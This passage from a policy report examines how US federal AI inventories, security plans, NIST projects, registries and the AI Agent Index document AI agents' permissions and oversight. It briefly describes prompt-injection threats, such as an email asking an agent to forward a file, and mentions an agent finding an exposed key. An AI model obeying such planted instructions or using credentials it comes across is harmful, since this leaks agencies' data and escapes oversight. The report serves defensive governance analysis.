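The short form can incidentally provide useful information. USITC listed Copilot both for prioritising incoming email and for searching agency information, so the same product may combine text from strangers with internal records. But these could be separate features with separate permissions, and the table does not show whether Copilot can send anything out.

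### One product, several ways to report it

The agencies' lists differ partly because consolidated reporting is optional. GovExec linked 102 individual entries to Microsoft Copilot, so many officials still write separate entries for commercial assistants. At HHS, the Office for Civil Rights wrote one in the main inventory for a pilot that uses Copilot in Outlook for "faster correspondence with public", according to FedScoop. But the department listed "xAI gov", a tool for drafting documents and managing social-media posts, only on its commercial list, so a reader who searched only the main inventory would miss it.

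The commercial list matters because many employees have these products. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the 24 largest agencies had each given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees, FedScoop reported. That means at least 180,000 employees had access. Most of them may use the chatbot only to write or summarise text, but a supplier can add agent features to a product that an agency already owns, and the answers on the short form would stay the same.

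OMB's argument about practicality is convincing for grammar checkers and meeting transcripts, where thousands of nearly identical entries would take time to write and make the important ones harder to find. It is less convincing for agents, because an agency wouldn't need to describe every instance. If its administrators set the same permissions for every user of a product, a single entry could describe those permissions.

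### What surveys find

Surveys suggest that agencies have more agents than the few labelled entries indicate. In March 2026 the research firm Market Connections surveyed more than 200 federal technology executives about agentic AI. According to Government Executive's *Agencies eye agentic AI but readiness questions linger*, 15 percent said their agencies were implementing or had implemented it. Another 53 percent said theirs were exploring it or planning pilots, and 6 percent said theirs were not yet considering it.

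The software company ServiceNow, which sells AI agents and tools for overseeing them, commissioned the survey. Market Connections belongs to GovExec, which also owns the publication that reported the results. A finding that agencies want agents but lack oversight serves ServiceNow's commercial interests. That doesn't make it false, but the figures warrant more caution than a government count would.

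The 15 percent is also a share of executives, not of agencies or systems. It amounts to a little over 30 people, and several could work for the same department. Some may have meant an agent feature in commercial software that needs no individual entry, or a project that the inventory would list as pre-deployment. The survey therefore can't show how many agents are missing from the inventory.

The survey's questions about oversight cover facts that the inventory form mostly leaves out. Almost 90 percent of respondents said they required logs of all actions, but only 29 percent had documented procedures for an emergency shutdown. For high-risk data such as benefits claims, 78 percent said an employee had to approve high-risk actions. For low- and moderate-risk data, more than 90 percent favoured periodic checks.

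Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. Only 8 percent of respondents said their agencies had a defined framework for responding to incidents, but 84 percent reported documented policies for escalating problems and 78 percent reported a structured review after incidents. Respondents may have taken "framework" to mean something more formal, or the questions may have gone to different groups. Either way, a reported policy is weak evidence of how any particular agent works.

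Market Connections surveyed another 200 technology managers from defence and civilian agencies in June 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *From Experimentation to Execution* (2026) presents that survey. Workday, another software company with products to sell to government, sponsored the report. The defence managers' answers would also be hard to compare with the inventory, which leaves out their department.

New Zealand's 2026 survey is a better comparison because a government agency ran it and asked organisations to report their uses of AI. The Government Digital Delivery Agency's *cross-agency survey of use cases for artificial intelligence (AI)* covered core public-service agencies and selected other public bodies. Fifty-nine organisations reported 545 uses, compared with 272 from 70 organisations in the previous survey. Of the 545 uses, 167 were in operation, about three times as many as before.

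Agentic AI was the third most common technology in New Zealand's survey, after generative AI and natural language processing and ahead of machine learning. GSA's list has the same top two technologies, but it has six entries for machine learning and only one for agentic AI. New Zealand may have more agents, or its officials may use the term more broadly. The New Zealand survey is also newer than the 2025 US inventory, and consolidated reporting may have kept some commercial agents off GSA's main list.

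The New Zealand agency's summary ranks the technologies but doesn't give the number of uses for each, so agentic AI could be third with 20 uses or with 100. It also combines planned and operational uses. Still, the ranking is some evidence that agents are more common in government than one entry in 49 would suggest.

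## Security files and agent registries: whether other records hold the missing facts

An agency that describes an agent poorly in its inventory may still have a good record of it elsewhere. A federal system needs security approval before use, and the staff who handle approvals routinely deal with accounts and permissions. The best defence of the present inventory is therefore that it doesn't have to repeat these details. If it names the approved system, as the 2025 form does, an auditor can ask for the security file.

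There are good reasons to keep these facts in security files rather than repeat them in inventories. Security staff understand permissions better than most of the officials who fill in inventories, and two copies of the same facts will eventually differ. But this arrangement works only if the security file describes the agent as well as the system it runs on.

### What a security plan records

A system security plan describes a federal system's purpose, its hardware and software, the other systems it connects to and how the agency protects it. The agency chooses the protections, called controls, from SP 800-53, a catalogue by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An assessor tests the controls, and the agency writes a schedule for fixing any weaknesses. A senior official reads these documents and decides whether to accept the remaining risk and grant an authorization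 to operate (ATO).

Several security controls already suit agents. One requires the agency to specify the privileges of each account, including accounts that only software uses, and to review them regularly. Others cover logs, configuration changes and least privilege, the principle that an account should have only the permissions it needs. If an agent has its own account, a thorough security file could cover its credential, its log and much of what it can do.

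The file can still omit the agent, because an ATO covers a whole system. Both versions of the invoice agent could run under the finance system's existing approval. If an employee connects an agent to her own login, the file will list her account but not the agent. A plan may also describe how the agency sets permissions without listing them. For example, it could reasonably include only the sentence "The system owner reviews all accounts every quarter." An auditor would then have to open the account settings to find out which suppliers' records an agent can change.

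Hostile text fits the catalogue even less well. The catalogue has a control for checking the data that enters a system, which helps against malformed input such as a command typed into a date field. But an email that asks an agent to forward a file is well-formed, so it can pass that check.

The inventory's reference to the security file is not very reliable either, as the Interior Department's 52 reversed answers on security approval suggest. The short form for common commercial AI has no column for security approval. Agencies don't normally publish security plans, so outsiders can't check how many mention an agent's permissions.

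### NIST's work on agents

NIST plans to adapt its catalogue of security controls for AI. It is building on the existing controls because, as *COSAiS Use Cases* explains, the security of AI is "closely intertwined" with that of the infrastructure it runs on. It plans five overlays, each of which selects and adjusts controls for one kind of system. Two are for agents, one covering agents that work alone and the other covering teams of agents.

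NIST had aimed to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, and to work on one overlay at a time. A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both agent overlays as proposals. The only overlay text it offered was an annotated outline from January 2026, for AI that makes predictions. The new item in the October 2026 update was the project's name, which changed because an executive order had told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

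A second NIST project deals with how a computer system identifies an agent and determines what it may do. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, published in February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked companies and agencies what information an agent's identity should include, how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection. They proposed to work on identification, permissions, acting on a person's behalf, logging and the origin of the text an agent reads. Those topics cover most of the eight facts from the attack tests. The clearest omissions are outward channels and model versions.

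The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of them, but the NCCoE, the NIST centre in charge, was still inviting comments to help it write a draft project description, according to its web page *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project is meant to produce a practice guide after that.

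NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, draws on the responses and on conversations with people who build agents. It reports that employees commonly give agents their own passwords, and that developers equip agents with long-lived keys and often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The PocketOS agent found a key in a similar way. The post also warns that people who receive too many approval requests start clicking "allow" without reading them, so an inventory answer of "an employee approves each action" may be less reassuring than it sounds. It gives no figures on how common these problems are. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on October 27.

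The most complete part of this work concerns tokens, the temporary digital passes that let software into other systems. On September 15, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting them. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. Protecting tokens well would make a stolen one less useful, but it would do less to stop an attacker from manipulating an agent into misusing its own valid token.

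Outside groups have told the government much the same. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, wrote that agents and their users expect finer control over access than most organisations have put in place. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, commented that existing security frameworks do not fully address agents. An inventory that relies on the security file therefore relies on a document for which NIST has not yet written rules on agents, though some agencies may have written good rules of their own.

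### Lists of components

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the parts in a program. The supplier normally produces it. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI models and their datasets. CycloneDX can also record which outside services a program calls and whether data flows in or out.

Component lists are useful when researchers discover a flaw in a common component, because an agency can search for every program that contains it. An agency could search for a model in the same way, which would help if a new attack worked especially well on one version. A component list is probably the best place to record a model's exact version, provided the supplier includes any substitute model.

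A supplier's component list is a poor place to record permissions. The supplier writes it before the customer sets up the agent, so two agencies that buy the same product receive the same list, even if one of them lets the agent open all its files. Even if such lists help agencies deal with flawed components, that would be weak evidence that they protect against prompt injection, which can succeed when every component works as its maker intended.

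### Registries that give agents an identity

An agent registry comes closer to supplying the facts an inventory lacks. The organisation that runs the agents keeps the registry, usually within the software that manages employees' accounts. In the design described in Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, a person must approve an entry listing an agent's purpose, owner, permitted tools and level of risk before the agent goes into use. The agent then receives a short-lived credential tied to its registered identity. Infosys sells services of this kind and is describing how a registry should work. NIST's August post confirms that many suppliers are building such systems but reports no results from them.

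A registry that issues credentials has an advantage over a yearly form because it can enforce its own entries. If an agent's entry omits the payments database, the agent's credential won't give it access to that database. An official who forgets to register a new tool will find that the agent can't use it, whereas failing to update a public inventory entry causes no immediate problem.

But this works only for agents that have their own identity. Neither version of the invoice agent does, since the first uses an employee's login and the second uses the finance office's shared account. NIST also points out that agents on employees' own computers make a central registry harder to maintain. A registry can therefore miss agents, as an inventory can, and the missing ones may be those that staff set up in a hurry.

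Some people want registries that work across organisations. IETF's *Agent Identity Registry* (2026), a draft circulated in April through the internet standards body, would have competing registrars issue identities to agents. Agents on machines with special security hardware would get the highest level of trust, while others could join at a lower level and build a reputation. This could help a government website identify who is responsible for a visiting agent. It wouldn't show how much damage the agent could do, because an agent with a verified identity can still follow instructions in a malicious email. The standards body has not adopted the draft.

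### The AI Agent Index

Outsiders can document agents in some detail without access to internal files. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes 30 widely used products as they stood at the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to be publicly available, able to change things on a computer and capable of at least three tool calls in a row without help. Seven experts used public documents to fill in 45 fields for each product, and a second person checked every answer. The checks produced disagreements in only 37 of the 1,350 fields.

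The experts found no public information for 227 entries. Most of these gaps (135) were in the eight safety fields, which had 240 entries in total.

| Type of product | Products | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser agents | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat products with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

For 25 of the 30 products, the developer had disclosed no results from its own safety tests, and 23 products had no information about tests by outsiders. Only four had a safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model. This matters because the attack tests showed that the same model can be much easier to attack in one setting than in another.

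These figures measure disclosure, so a company with thorough but confidential tests would look bad. The researchers gave every developer four weeks to correct its entry. Fewer than a quarter replied, and only four sent substantive comments. Some products have surely changed since the cutoff date.

The business products had the most gaps, and they are the ones that appear in the federal inventory. The AI Agent Index lists Salesforce's Agentforce, which GSA's one labelled agent seems to use, as well as agents from Microsoft and ServiceNow. On six of the 13 business platforms, an event such as a new email can start an agent that then works without human involvement. For seven of them, the documents describe safeguards that the customer can set up but no way to isolate the agent from other systems.

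For customisable products, the researchers recorded the most capable version that a customer could readily set up. The Index can therefore give an official a rough idea of the most a product could do, but it doesn't show what a particular agency allows it to do. Staufer and colleagues call an agent built on such a platform a joint product, because the supplier can't foresee every use and the customer can't inspect the model. A full description would need information from both.

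Governments could immediately adopt the Index's separate answers for "none found", "none" and "not applicable". Federal inventories often leave a blank that could mean any of the three.

### Attackers, weekly changes and staff time

The most serious objection to fuller entries is that some details need to stay secret. If an entry revealed that an agent pays refunds below $50 without approval, someone would claim an undeserved refund just under that limit.

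Hiding the details provides limited protection, though, because an attacker can email many offices and see which ones respond. If an agent is safe only while nobody knows its permissions, the agency should narrow those permissions.

OMB already requires agencies that can't release some details of a use to remove only those details and publish the rest. It also bars them from withholding a use merely to avoid embarrassment or conceal a mistake. An agency could therefore disclose that an agent can't change bank details while withholding the name of the tool that reads them.

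Yearly forms can't keep up with weekly changes to an agent's settings, but this is less of a problem for its limits. An administrator might rewrite an agent's instructions every Monday without affecting the statement in its entry that it "can't open payment records". The agency would need to update the entry only when that limit changed, and software that manages the agent's account could flag the change automatically.

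Those limits have to apply to the agent as a whole, since permissions can be more dangerous together than apart. Booth and colleagues raise a related question about the sensitivity of data once an agent has combined them. An entry could list each permission accurately and still leave the reader to work out the danger of combining them.

More questions would also take staff time. Besides typing the answers, officials have to find the systems, interpret the rules, coordinate with other offices and check what they receive, as Das and Guha note. Eight extra questions about all 3,611 federal uses would require 28,888 answers. At GSA they would require 392, most of them about systems that can't act. If ten of GSA's 49 entries involved agents, asking only about those would require 80 answers. Finding the ten might well be harder than answering the questions, but an agency ought to know which of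 its software can act in other systems anyway.

Some officials would leave the new fields blank, but an auditor could then see which agencies had not answered and ask them why.

### A public summary and a full record

Layered disclosure would deal with much of the secrecy problem. The public would get a short summary of each agent, while auditors, inspectors general and security staff could read the full record. The European Union's planned database of high-risk AI is a partial precedent, because it will have a non-public section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

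The resemblance is limited, because the EU's AI Act requires less information in the non-public section than in the public one. In the non-public section, for example, a supplier doesn't have to describe what data the system uses or how it works. A layered record for agents would instead put the most detail in the restricted part.

There is also little practical experience with the database so far. Peljto and colleagues still called it a future database in 2026. Under the AI Act as originally passed, the rules for these systems would have applied from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

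Suppose a government purchasing office has a customer-service agent like the online shop's, which answers questions about late deliveries. Its record might look like this:

| Fact | Public summary | Restricted record |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and permitted actions | Looks up orders, opens cases and sends replies | The name of each tool and every operation it allows |
| Read or write access | Can create cases but can't change orders or payments | The exact settings for each database |
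| Credential | Its own account, which opens only the order of the customer who is writing | The account's name, its full permissions and how long each key lasts, but never the key itself |
| Untrusted sources | Customers' emails and notes from couriers | Every mailbox and database field that outsiders can write to |
| Outward channels | Email, only to the address on the order | The software that enforces this and any exceptions |
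| Human approval | An employee must approve every refund | Who can approve refunds and how the software blocks the rest |
| Logging and shutdown | The office logs every action and can disable the account | Where the log is, who can stop the agent and when they last practised |
| Model version and last change | The supplier, the product and the date when its permissions last changed | The exact model, any substitutes and a history of changes |

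The public column is about 80 words and contains only what a competent attacker would already expect. A supplier could still learn from it that the agent can't redirect her payments, and a journalist could ask why the permissions changed the week before a data leak. If the office gave the agent an account that could open every order, an honest official would have to rewrite the public line about its credential.

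Whether to publish the exact model is a close call. Publishing it would let researchers warn the office about a newly discovered weakness, but attackers could use the same information. Withholding it does the public little harm as long as somebody inside government checks for such warnings.

The restricted records should probably stay with each agency. A single file listing the permissions of every federal AI agent would be very valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and OMB has no obvious need for it. Auditors could ask for the records they want, as they do with security plans.

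Readers of the summary would have to trust that it matched the full record, and that both matched the live system. An inspector general could test this by comparing the account settings of 20 agents a year with what the agency had published. The comparison would also give the first measure of how many agent entries are out of date.
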